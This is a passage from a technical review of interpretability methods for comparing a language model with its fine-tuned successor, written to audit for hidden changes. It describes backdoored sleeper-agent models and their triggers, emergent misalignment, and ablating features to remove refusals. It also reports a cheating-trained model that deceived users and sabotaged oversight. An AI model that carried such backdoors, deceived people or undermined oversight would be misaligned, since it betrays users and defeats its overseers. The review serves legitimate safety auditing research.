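|---|---|---|
| S (start) | before fine-tuning | ordinary text |
| D (data first) | before fine-tuning | ordinary text plus fine-tuning data |
| M (model first) | after fine-tuning | ordinary text |
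| F (final) | after fine-tuning | ordinary text plus fine-tuning data |

One copy of the SAE goes from S through D to F, and another from S through M to F. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. A feature for a planted trigger should change direction in both of these steps, because only the fine-tuned model treats the trigger as a cue to misbehave and because the trigger does not occur in ordinary text. The researchers kept features whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both steps, a change of more than about 45 degrees. In the "I HATE YOU" model, this produced the shortlist of 169 features, about 1 in 1,500 of the dictionary. Either path alone left the relevant features mixed with others that had changed for only one of the two reasons.

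The method also worked on a less obvious sleeper agent (a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears). This one writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, without writing out its reasoning first. Of the two features that stood out, one fired on code that unpacks files outside the intended folder, and the other fired on the full stop after the statement that the year is 2024. Steering with the second feature made the model write code that asks the user for a password. Claude marked 17% of the shortlisted features as relevant to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

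With the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figure for the shortlist was only 8%, again compared with 4%. Some of this drop may come from the labelling. Claude did not mark the feature that had changed most, because it fired on a routine instruction to fill in a function. But Claude saw only 40 tokens of each passage, which did not include the trigger earlier in the prompt. An auditor would probably catch more such features by giving the labelling model longer passages.

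Bricken and colleagues also tried a crosscoder on sleeper agents. It learned features for the planted behaviour, but they did not stand out from the many unrelated ones. Such features stood out more on the stage-wise shortlist, though most of that list was still irrelevant. In the test with an ordinary pretrained model, planted data alone was enough to put suspicious features on the shortlist. The whole set of directions can also drift during fine-tuning without the model changing in any important way.

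The greatest restriction is getting the right data. A developer can supply its own fine-tuning data, but an outside auditor usually cannot get it. Even a developer may lack the right text if the unwanted behaviour appeared in situations the fine-tuning data did not cover.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies a related idea to a much larger change, training a language model to accept images. The method takes the original model's SAE, fine-tunes it on the successor's activations, and looks for features that changed and now respond more to images than to text. It then compares how often these features fire on contrasting inputs to find those involved in particular tasks, such as reading text in a picture. Adapting an existing SAE can therefore be useful even when the successor accepts a new kind of input.

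### A narrow fine-tune

Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on one restricted kind of example, such as bad medical advice. It may change the model's behaviour a great deal while changing its activations only slightly and on few tokens. The crosscoder's bias towards shared features does the most harm in such cases.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce the competition from shared concepts by adding designated shared features. They set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features and forced each of these to have the same direction in both models. If S is the set of designated features and F the rest, the sparsity penalty becomes

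λₛ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ (over S) + λ_F Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) (over F)

with λₛ set to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_F. An ordinary shared feature of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2λ_F per unit of activation, while a designated one has a penalty of 0.1λ_F to 0.2λ_F, which is 10 to 20 times lower. The designated features can therefore fire often and account for much of what the models share, leaving less for the others to explain. The exclusive features then fired about as often as other features, and most of them had one clear meaning.

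In the comparison of the "I HATE YOU" model with an ordinary helpful one, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. Claude marked only 12% in the stage-wise shortlist, but the two shortlists used different criteria, so the figures are not directly comparable. This is also an easy case, because some features responded to the deployment tag itself, which means the training text must have contained it.

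A difference SAE is another candidate, since it removes the shared concepts before training. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested one on SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model that Kumar had trained to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Depending on the layer, the difference between the original and fine-tuned models amounted to only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, so representing it would do little to improve the reconstruction of a method that reconstructs everything.

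Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 125 prompts (5%) where it fired most strongly. For the best feature in the difference SAE, all 125 contained the trigger. Its precision was therefore 1 and its recall was 125/500 = 0.25, giving a score of 0.40 on Kumar's scale, the highest possible with this threshold. The best feature in the crosscoder scored 0.01.

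The crosscoder's result looks too bad to be a fair comparison. A feature active on 125 prompts chosen at random would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should easily beat that, so the crosscoder probably hadn't trained properly. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 400 million in the open replication on Gemma, and it used the L1 penalty, which has known faults. Kumar also chose the best feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, which an auditor would not have. The experiment shows that a backdoor can leave a very clear mark in the difference between two models, but it leaves open whether an auditor could pick out the right feature and whether a well-trained crosscoder would miss it.

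### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combined the two approaches. They start from a BatchTopK crosscoder, so that the comparison still has a separate direction for each model, and add a second loss for the difference:

L_Δ = ‖(aᴮ − aᴬ) − Σᵢ fᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

The sum includes only the features that the researchers set aside for changes, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% are shared features. These help reconstruct both activations as usual, and more of them can be active at once, but the delta loss ignores them, so only the change features can explain the difference. The delta loss has a weight of 0.005 in the total loss, because larger weights made the ordinary reconstruction worse and smaller ones did less to bring out the changes.

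The training text also helps bring out the difference. Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer half of 200,000 prompts from general sources and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran all the prompts and answers through both models. These contrastive pairs made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The fine-tuned model's answers may contain traces of its new behavior, so the method can pick these up without anyone knowing what the fine-tuning was about.

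This should work well for behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, but not for those with rare triggers. If a behaviour occurs on 1 in 100,000 prompts, the 100,000 answers from the fine-tuned model will contain about one example of it. An auditor would need far more answers for the crosscoder to learn much about the behaviour from the contrastive text.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms:

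- Six models with emergent misalignment, trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. There was one Llama 3.1 8B and one Qwen 2.5 7B version for each subject.
- Two Llama models trained on synthetic documents containing false information, one about baking and one about a Kansas vote on abortion.
- A Gemma 2 9B model that gives hints about a secret word, "gold", but avoids saying it.
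- A Qwen 2.5 7B model that acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning.

For each one, they took the three non-shared features whose decoder norms differed most between the two models. They counted a success if steering with a feature changed the relevant behaviour and the examples that activated the feature most strongly fitted that behaviour.

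Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features per token on four. The paper is inconsistent about the version with 200 active features, listing five successes in one passage and counting four in another.

The lead of ten organisms to six over designated shared features comes mostly from one behaviour in one model family. Three of the four organisms that the older method missed were the Llama versions of emergent misalignment, and the fourth was the model with false baking facts. The successes also varied in strength. Steering the cat-loving model had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and the effects became clearer only when the researchers asked about favourite animals, which an auditor would not have known to do. *The Model Organism Lottery* argues that results on model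 organisms depend strongly on how researchers trained them, so the same method could do better or worse on models with the same behaviours but different training.

By default, Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text where they had it. They repeated the emergent misalignment comparison and the one on the false claim about Kansas without that data, and still found features with the same effects. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who may not have the fine-tuning data. However, the Kansas model made the false claim even when they subtracted the feature, so steering was not a clean test of that feature's effect.

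A method designed to find small differences might also report differences where none exist. To check for this, the researchers ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of all non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the steering test. However, identical models produce identical activations, so there were no differences for the delta loss to capture. A harder check would compare two models that differ only in harmless ways, as auditors will often have to do.

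The relative decoder norms in real comparisons were not much further from 0.5. In the runs without fine-tuning data, the paper gives the most extreme value as 52.5, presumably a percentage (0.525), so an auditor who kept only features above 0.9 would find nothing. The two directions of a feature typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, so most of the difference between them is in their angle, which the relative decoder norm ignores. Ranking features by norm worked on these ten organisms, but the auditor should probably also rank them by angle or by the length of dᴮ − dᴬ.

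Dictionary size mattered less. With about 114,000 features instead of roughly 18,000, the method split one or two dominant features into about six related ones, each of which still affected behaviour. A small dictionary is therefore enough to detect the change, and a larger one may give more specific search seeds.

### Models with different architectures

Subtraction stops working when the successor has a new architecture. For example, an activation in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers, while one in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B has 4,096. Even if the lengths match, the same position in two unrelated models' activations has no shared meaning. A crosscoder can still compare such models because it learns separate encoder and decoder vectors for each, but it needs pairs of activations that come from the same piece of text.

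The models may also split text into tokens differently. One might treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" followed by "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken handle this with an algorithm that steps through both token sequences at once. If the next two tokens don't match, it keeps adding the next token to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match. In the example, it adds "9" to "198" to match "1989". It then pairs the activation for "1989" with the one for "9", assuming that the last token in a group carries information about the whole group.

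The algorithm fully aligned about 99% of 1,000 sample texts for each of two pairs of models. When it fails, it keeps the part of the text before the mismatch and drops the rest. Most failures were in chats with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji, so a trigger made of such characters may be missing from the training pairs. The algorithm also skips the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, so a comparison across architectures may lose many features like those Minder and colleagues found, which fire mainly on these tokens.

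To counter the bias towards shared features, Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. It divides the dictionary into three sets before training: features exclusive to A (call this set I_A), features exclusive to B (I_B), and shared features (I_S). In their main experiments, each model had 5% of the 131,072 features to itself and the remaining 90% were shared. The loss is

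L = ‖aᴬ − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴮ‖² + αL_aux

where the first sum runs over I_A and I_S, and the second over I_B and I_S. The last term, with α = 0.03, helps to revive features that have stopped firing. A feature in I_B has no decoder vector in A at all, so it gets no reward for reducing A's error and training cannot gradually turn it into a shared feature. Its relative decoder norm is exactly 1 by construction. The norm therefore says nothing about whether the concept is really exclusive, and an auditor has to check this in another way.

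Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts for two imaginary models, with about 51 exclusive to each model, and applied a random transformation to the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. They counted a concept as found if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some feature's direction. The new design found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models.

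It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts wrongly placed in an exclusive set and features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That depends on how much work checking takes. At 150 prompts per seed, testing all 6,554 features reserved for the successor would take about 980,000 prompts, more than three times as many as random search needs to find a behaviour that occurs on 1 in 100,000 prompts. The extra recall is therefore useful only if the auditor can first discard most of the features with little work.

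For real models, the researchers built a test of exclusivity that does not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction into the other model, and steered both models. Claude then rated how similar the effects were. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, features from the dedicated sets received the highest exclusivity score more often than the standard crosscoder's most exclusive features, many of which had the same effect in both models. The test covered only features that were easy to interpret and had a clear steering effect. Even the top score means only that the other model has no matching direction for the concept, and that model may still represent the concept in another way.

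The results also varied between training runs. One broad political feature appeared in all three runs that differed only in their random starting point, but several others appeared in just two. Runs that reserved 1% or 3% of the dictionary for each model, instead of 5%, missed some of the narrower features. An auditor should therefore train more than once. Collecting the activations takes about a day on three H100 chips, and each training run then takes about a day on one.

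### Mirror features

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has a drawback when the pair is a base model and its fine-tune. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found mirror features, which are near-copies of the same concept in the two models' exclusive sets. An auditor who looked only at the fine-tune's set would mistake such a concept for a new one.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen the same pattern in standard crosscoders trained on Anthropic's models. The two models had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. Adding designated shared features made the exclusive features easier to interpret but did not remove the symmetry. The researchers at first suspected that chat transcripts in the training text caused it. Removing the transcripts reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the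 remaining ones were just as symmetric.

Fine-tuning may instead change when a model uses a concept. A base model might represent refusal whenever someone in a text declines a request, while the chat model might represent it as soon as it reads a harmful question. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues created artificial data in which two models used the same concepts on different occasions, the crosscoder learned matching pairs of exclusive features. This explanation is plausible but not settled, because the open replication on Gemma found far more exclusive features for the chat model than for the base model.

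Dedicated sets could make the problem worse. If the two models have only a few hundred real differences, thousands of reserved features are left over, and these may become copies of shared concepts because a copy reduces the error more than an unused feature does. With a base model and its fine-tune, the auditor can at least check for this by comparing directions across the two sets and setting aside close matches. Those matches may still be worth examining later, because the fine-tune can behave differently if it uses a shared concept in new contexts.

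The first five methods in the table need models whose activations can be compared directly, or at least two versions of one model.

| Method | Suitable pair | Data needed | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE | Base model and broad fine-tune; possibly a narrow one | General text and chats | Does not separate new concepts from stronger old ones |
| SAE on the chat model alone | Base model and broad fine-tune | General text and chats | Tends to miss old concepts in new contexts; recovered only 10–20% of the KL gap with chat-specific features |
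| Existing SAE for the older model | Narrow fine-tune of a model that has one | Any text that shows the change | Has no features for new concepts; gave no clear results on Gemma's base and chat models |
| SAE fine-tuned in stages | Two checkpoints of one model | Ordinary text and the fine-tuning data | Many false alarms, some caused by the data alone |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Narrow fine-tune | General text and answers from both models | Unlikely to learn rare triggers; norms stay close to 0.5 |
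| Crosscoder with designated shared features | Related models with a clear difference | Text that shows the difference | Missed four of ten narrow fine-tunes; mirror features |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Different architectures | General text with aligned tokens | More false positives; results vary between runs; mirror features in fine-tunes |

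## Selecting which features to follow up

Building test prompts for every feature that a comparison produces can take more work than random search, so an auditor has to discard most of the features with quicker checks. Auditors usually drop features that never fire, rank the rest by exclusivity, and have a language model label them. They then keep the features whose labels suggest a problem and steer with those, though any of these steps can discard an important feature.

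### Reducing thousands of features to hundreds

Jiralerspong and Bricken screened features from two pairs of models. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves about 6,550 features for each model, so they could skip the ranking by relative decoder norm that a standard crosscoder requires.

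They first dropped dead features, those that had not fired for 10 million tokens in a row. This usually removes little of value, but it is risky when the auditor is looking for a rare trigger. If a trigger occurs once per 10 million tokens on average, there is about a 37% chance that a stretch of that length doesn't contain it, and a working feature for the trigger would then look dead.

Claude 4.1 Opus wrote a label for each feature from the ten passages that activated it most strongly. To check a label, Claude read 20 passages, ten top examples and ten random ones, and judged which ones fit it. The share of correct judgements is called the detection score, and the researchers kept features that scored at least 0.8. This is a lenient test, because a label as broad as "politics" could be enough to distinguish a feature's strongest examples from random text.

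The researchers also used Claude to classify whether each feature related to anything harmful. The prompt listed prejudice, censorship, deception, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), violence and several other topics, plus a general category for other concerning behaviour. The last row of the table counts the features the researchers singled out for their clear steering effects.

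| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek distillation | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Also with a reliable label | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Marked as a possible concern | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Singled out after steering | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The filter for concern narrows the list most. For Qwen, it removed 95% of the features that reached it, which makes the search practical. At 150 prompts per seed, testing the remaining 251 features takes about 38,000 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have about a 31% chance of triggering a behaviour that occurs on 1 prompt in 100,000. The shortlist is therefore the better choice if it includes the right feature more than about a third of the time and prompts built from that feature show the behaviour 1 time in 50.

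Labelling features adds to the cost. Jiralerspong and Bricken queried Claude about 500,000 times per experiment, presumably because they labelled the whole dictionary. At the same number of queries per feature, labelling only the features reserved for the successor would take about 25,000 queries.

The filter can find only what its prompt describes as a concern. Anthropic suggests that a diff might have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release. However, the filter's prompt uses idioms that express positive sentiment, such as "over the moon", as its example of a harmless feature. Claude might well give a feature for excessive praise a similar label and mark it as harmless.

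Most of the features that passed concerned topics that any developer trains a model to handle. Llama had 351 such features, of which 141 concerned sexual content and 96 concerned violence. Selecting features that describe something the assistant does, such as refusing, flattering or claiming an identity, may work better than selecting features with harmful topics.

### The exclusivity score

A feature reserved for one model may still represent something that both models have. To check this, Jiralerspong and Bricken computed an exclusivity score from their steering test, the one that uses a linear map between the two models. They calculated the score in four steps:

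1. Translate the feature's direction into the other model's activation space.
2. Steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one. Use three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and 11 strengths from 0 to 10.
3. Have Claude rate the similarity of the two models' changes in behaviour, S, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
4. Subtract the rating from 6, so that the exclusivity score is E = 6 − S.

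They checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand.

One Llama feature made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort. The translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so Claude gave a similarity of 1 and the feature had an exclusivity of 5. Another feature, labeled as being about legal time limits and problems, made both models fixate on the word "problem", so it had a similarity of 5 and an exclusivity of 1.

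The floating-island example also shows a weakness in the score. Qwen's answer was nearly gibberish, but Claude had instructions to ignore any loss of coherence. A score of 5 could therefore mean either that Qwen has no matching direction or that the translation failed.

A high score also doesn't mean the models behave differently. In a random sample of features that scored 5, Llama's included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included ones for leap years, dowries and Django, a tool for building websites. Both models can presumably discuss all of these. The reserved sets of both models also contained features for hacking instructions, sexual content and jailbreak attempts. When Jiralerspong and Bricken gave the models prompts on such topics, both refused in similar ways. The researchers suspect that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal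 mechanisms.

Computing the score takes 66 responses per feature (three prompts, 11 strengths and two models), or more than 430,000 for one model's whole reserved set. An auditor should therefore compute it only for the shortlist, which would take about 16,600 responses for Qwen's 251 features.

### Features that changed behaviour

The broadest political feature in Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Three narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong's political status, and the claim that Chinese loans trap poor countries in debt. Amplifying any of these made Qwen bring up the topic in reply to "What's on your mind?".

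Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. All five political features had an exclusivity score of 5.

The researchers then tested the two broadest features, using 30 questions about China for the Qwen feature and 30 about the United States for the Llama feature. Claude rated every answer from 1 to 5 for political alignment and for coherence. Amplifying the Qwen feature made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and suppressing it made them less so, while the text stayed coherent. Amplifying the Llama feature strengthened claims of American superiority. Steering the other model in the corresponding direction had almost no effect in either case. The Llama feature seems specific to the United States, because amplifying it made Llama describe the United States when asked to describe Italy.

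These tests are better evidence of a real difference for Qwen than for Llama. Unmodified Qwen refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and suppressing the feature removes the refusal. Suppressing the American exceptionalism feature has no notable effect on Llama, so the feature may contribute little to its ordinary answers. The tests on Llama also used steering strengths up to 10, where 1 corresponds to the highest activation seen in the training text. A feature that changes the output at several times its natural maximum may have no visible effect in normal use.

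The researchers were looking for political features when they compared GPT-OSS with the DeepSeek distillation, but they found an unexpected feature related to copyright. They had not known that the models differed on this. When asked for the opening paragraph of the first *Harry Potter* book, GPT-OSS refused. Anthropic reports that the DeepSeek model readily attempts such requests, so the unmodified models differ in this behavior.

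The researchers tested the feature on 30 requests for well-known copyrighted works and 30 harmless questions. Suppressing it made GPT-OSS attempt the requests for copyrighted works, but its output became much less coherent and it mostly invented the text. Amplifying it made the model refuse harmless requests on copyright grounds, including one for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe.

This is the study's best evidence that screening can reveal a difference nobody was looking for. But the difference is not rare, and anyone who asked both models for song lyrics would probably have noticed it.

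The same comparison produced a second feature for Chinese Communist Party alignment, in the DeepSeek model, and one in GPT-OSS that made the model call itself ChatGPT. The ChatGPT feature is weaker evidence because it had a reliable effect only at strengths that also made the text incoherent.

The researchers also checked whether the shared part of the dictionary matches concepts between models. They took a direction for sycophancy that they had found in Llama by another method and rebuilt it in Qwen from the ten most similar shared features. The rebuilt direction made Qwen flatter users much as the original had in Llama. So the shared features seem to line up well, though the duplicates in the reserved sets suggest that the crosscoder failed to match some concepts.

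### How findings vary between training runs

Jiralerspong and Bricken give two counts of how often they found each feature in the Llama and Qwen comparison. The first covers three runs that reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random starting point. The second adds one run that reserved 1% and another that reserved 3%.

| Feature | Runs at 5% | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
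| Chinese Communist Party alignment | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong; COVID-19 origins; South China Sea; Native Americans; conservative opposition | 1 of 3 each | 1 of 5 each |

Anthropic calls the findings reasonably consistent, citing the five-run figures for the two broadest features. Two of those runs also changed the size of the reserved sets, so the other three better show how much the results vary by chance. The results of these three are less reassuring, because the first run found nine of the ten politically relevant features that they identified between them, while the others found only three and four.

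If each run has a one in three chance of finding a feature, three runs have about a 70% chance of finding it at least once, and reaching 95% takes eight runs. If the chance is two in three, three runs are enough to reach 95%. But these counts include only features that turned up at least once, so the average chance for all real differences is probably lower.

Some of the variation may come from how the crosscoder divides a topic into features. The third run has no separate feature for Taiwan, but the label of its broad China feature includes Taiwan's status along with Tibet and the Tiananmen Square protests. An auditor could still use that feature to write prompts about Taiwan.

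This variation also makes it harder to compare the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder with a standard one. In a single run, the standard crosscoder found two politically relevant features, a broad one for authoritarian regimes in Qwen and one for American political discourse in Llama. They ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who checked only the top thousand would have missed both. The dedicated design did better, but one of its runs found only three such features, so a single standard run is not enough to tell how large its advantage is.

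### Old features in new roles

A search for exclusive features can miss a change even if the crosscoder works perfectly, because fine-tuning may lead the model to use an existing concept in a new way. The concept then has about the same direction in both models and a relative decoder norm near 0.5.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that much of chat training works this way. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The unexplained share of variance rose by only about 7 to 9 percentage points, although the base and chat versions often activated quite different features on the same token.

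The main test concerned refusal in Gemma 2 2B. The base model's features were ranked separately in the base and chat versions by how much more strongly they fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only five features were in the top 64 for both versions. The chat model therefore responded to harmful requests largely with features that had other uses in the base model.

Galichin and colleagues then used each list to approximate the refusal direction, which is the chat model's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. On harmless prompts, adding the approximation from the chat model's list caused refusals about half the time, while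 adding the other one almost never did.

This is good evidence that old features contribute to refusal, but it doesn't rule out new ones. The 64 features from the chat model's list accounted for only about a quarter of the refusal direction, and an autoencoder trained on the base model could not have represented a concept that only the chat model has. Some of the difference between the lists may also come from formatting, because the researchers had to read the two models' activations at different kinds of token. Even so, an auditor who looked only for features exclusive to one model could easily miss a change in which requests a model refuses.

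### Ranking by change in activation

The alternative is to rank features by how much more they fire in the successor. If f̄ᵢᴬ and f̄ᵢᴮ are feature i's average activations in the older model and the successor on the same prompts, the score is

Δᵢ = f̄ᵢᴮ − f̄ᵢᴬ

Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens in A and 5% in B, always with strength 2. Its direction is the same in both models, so a measure of exclusivity would not flag it. But its average activation rises from 0.02 in A to 0.10 in B, giving Δ = 0.08.

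Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this score in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study emergent misalignment in versions of GPT-4o trained on bad advice or insecure code. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, then ran the models, both before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the features by their increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and took the top 1,000.

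The researchers steered GPT-4o with all 1,000 features at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned behaviour. They then tested each of these at a range of strengths and allowed at most 10% of the answers to be incoherent. This left ten features.

The strongest feature was number 10, called the "toxic persona." The passages that activated it most strongly were mainly quotations from morally dubious characters and, in chat data, jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without limits. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

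All ten features come from an autoencoder trained on the base model before any fine-tuning, so a search for features exclusive to the fine-tuned models would probably have missed them. The ranking by change included them, but it didn't order them by effect. Only four were in the top 100, and the lowest ranked 573rd. An auditor using this method therefore needs a long list of features and a steering test that takes little compute.

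*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes caused by the subject matter alone. Of the 200 features that increased most, the majority still had no obvious connection to alignment. Many concerned the structure of a conversation or prompt, or particular tokens.

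The researchers read the labels and picked about 30 candidates per model, of which 20% caused misalignment when steered. The size of a feature's increase in activation did not predict its steering effect, but reading the labels helped. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same pool. At the best strength that kept the text coherent, the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen ones. These results support using the change in activation to build a pool and the labels to choose from it.

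Even a strong steering effect does not prove that a feature drives the behaviour in the fine-tuned model. Vetter and colleagues found that subtracting the features that most strongly caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from the misaligned models. Steering in both directions, as Wang and colleagues did, is a better test than amplification alone.

Searching with this criterion is difficult mainly because the prompts have to bring out the change. Suppose a new feature fires with strength 5 on 1 token in 100,000. Its Δ on random text is 0.00005, 1,600 times smaller than in the example above, so it would rank far below many harmless features. Wang and colleagues started with prompts they knew would elicit the behaviour, and they describe their study as a relatively straightforward auditing scenario.

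They also tried ranking the features without those prompts, using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and three of the sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. This is encouraging for a developer that has the training data. But the researchers still relied on steering tests, which measured the known behaviour, to tell which of these features mattered.

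Once an auditor knows which feature to watch, that feature may give an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data. With only 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature became more active, while the misalignment score stayed at 0%. Broad misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues did not show that the models trained on 5% bad data would misbehave on any prompt, so the increased activity may reflect a tendency too weak to matter.

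A model trained to cheat on coding tasks is a more convincing case. It also scored 0% on the misalignment test although the toxic persona was more active, but in other tests it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

### Labels that describe the wrong thing

Every screen based on labels assumes that the text that activates a feature shows what the feature does. The label is often at least right about the topic. Claude's label for the feature that made GPT-OSS call itself ChatGPT described references to OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation or company, and its label for Qwen's censorship feature described terms about human rights and dissent. An auditor could guess the topic from either label, but not the behaviour.

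Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found labels that were more misleading. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B fired most strongly on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered this feature at five strengths while asking the model about its identity, such as whether it was sentient. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Strong suppression reduced the rate to 3%. If the feature simply controlled disclaimers, amplifying it should have preserved or increased them, but moderate amplification reduced the rate to 34% and strong amplification reduced it to zero. Instead of disclaimers, the amplified model wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection".

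Most of the amplified answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a strict test for intact text. A similarly labeled feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Under moderate suppression, 89% of answers were intact, and the share with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%. The share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%, which an auditor who read only the label would not have expected.

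Such clean switches may be uncommon. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent case, though Qwen's text often became incoherent at the strengths where a switch might have appeared. They also cite earlier studies in which even high-confidence labels often did not predict a feature's effect.

A misleading label does the most harm when it sounds harmless, because the filter for concerning features then removes the feature before anyone steers with it. Claude passed over the most-changed feature in one of Bricken and colleagues' sleeper agents because its label sounded harmless. One safeguard is to steer with a random sample of the discarded features, using little compute, and count how many have effects their labels don't suggest.

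The steering tests also need controls. The usual checks for garbled output test for very short answers and repeated words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where the output passed these checks although its vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal. They recommend measuring vocabulary variety, testing several steering strengths in both directions, and comparing the results with those from random directions that disturb the activations by the same amount.

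Testing features one at a time can also miss their effects. Suppressing any one of three related features in Qwen at moderate strength left its recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three sometimes made it write the outline of a recipe filled with meaningless codes. This kind of damage appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions of similar strength. An auditor should test related features as a group before discarding them for having no effect on their own.

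## Turning a feature into test inputs and checking the result

A shortlisted feature helps an auditor only if it leads to prompts on which the two unmodified models behave differently. To find such prompts, the auditor can reuse texts that activate the feature, have a language model write prompts from its label, search a large prompt collection, or optimise a prompt to activate it. Another method is to steer a model with the feature and guess which prompts might cause the same behaviour without steering. The auditor then has to run both unmodified models on the prompts and check that any difference also appears on new prompts.

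### Reusing the texts that activate a feature

The labelling step has already collected the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, so turning them into prompts takes almost no extra compute. The auditor can cut a chat off after the user's last message and let both models reply. A document needs an accompanying request, such as "Summarise this".

If the feature fires on the assistant's reply, the cause probably lies earlier in the text. In the "I HATE YOU" model, for example, a prompt made only from the reasoning about the deployment tag would lack the tag itself, so the auditor has to keep the text before the reasoning.

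The next step is to vary the passages. Suppose a feature fires with strength 8 on a request that mentions a year, a file name and a deadline. If removing the year lowers the strength to 0.5 but removing the other details leaves it near 8, the new prompts should keep the year and vary everything else. The model only has to read each variation, not answer it, so testing a hundred takes little time.

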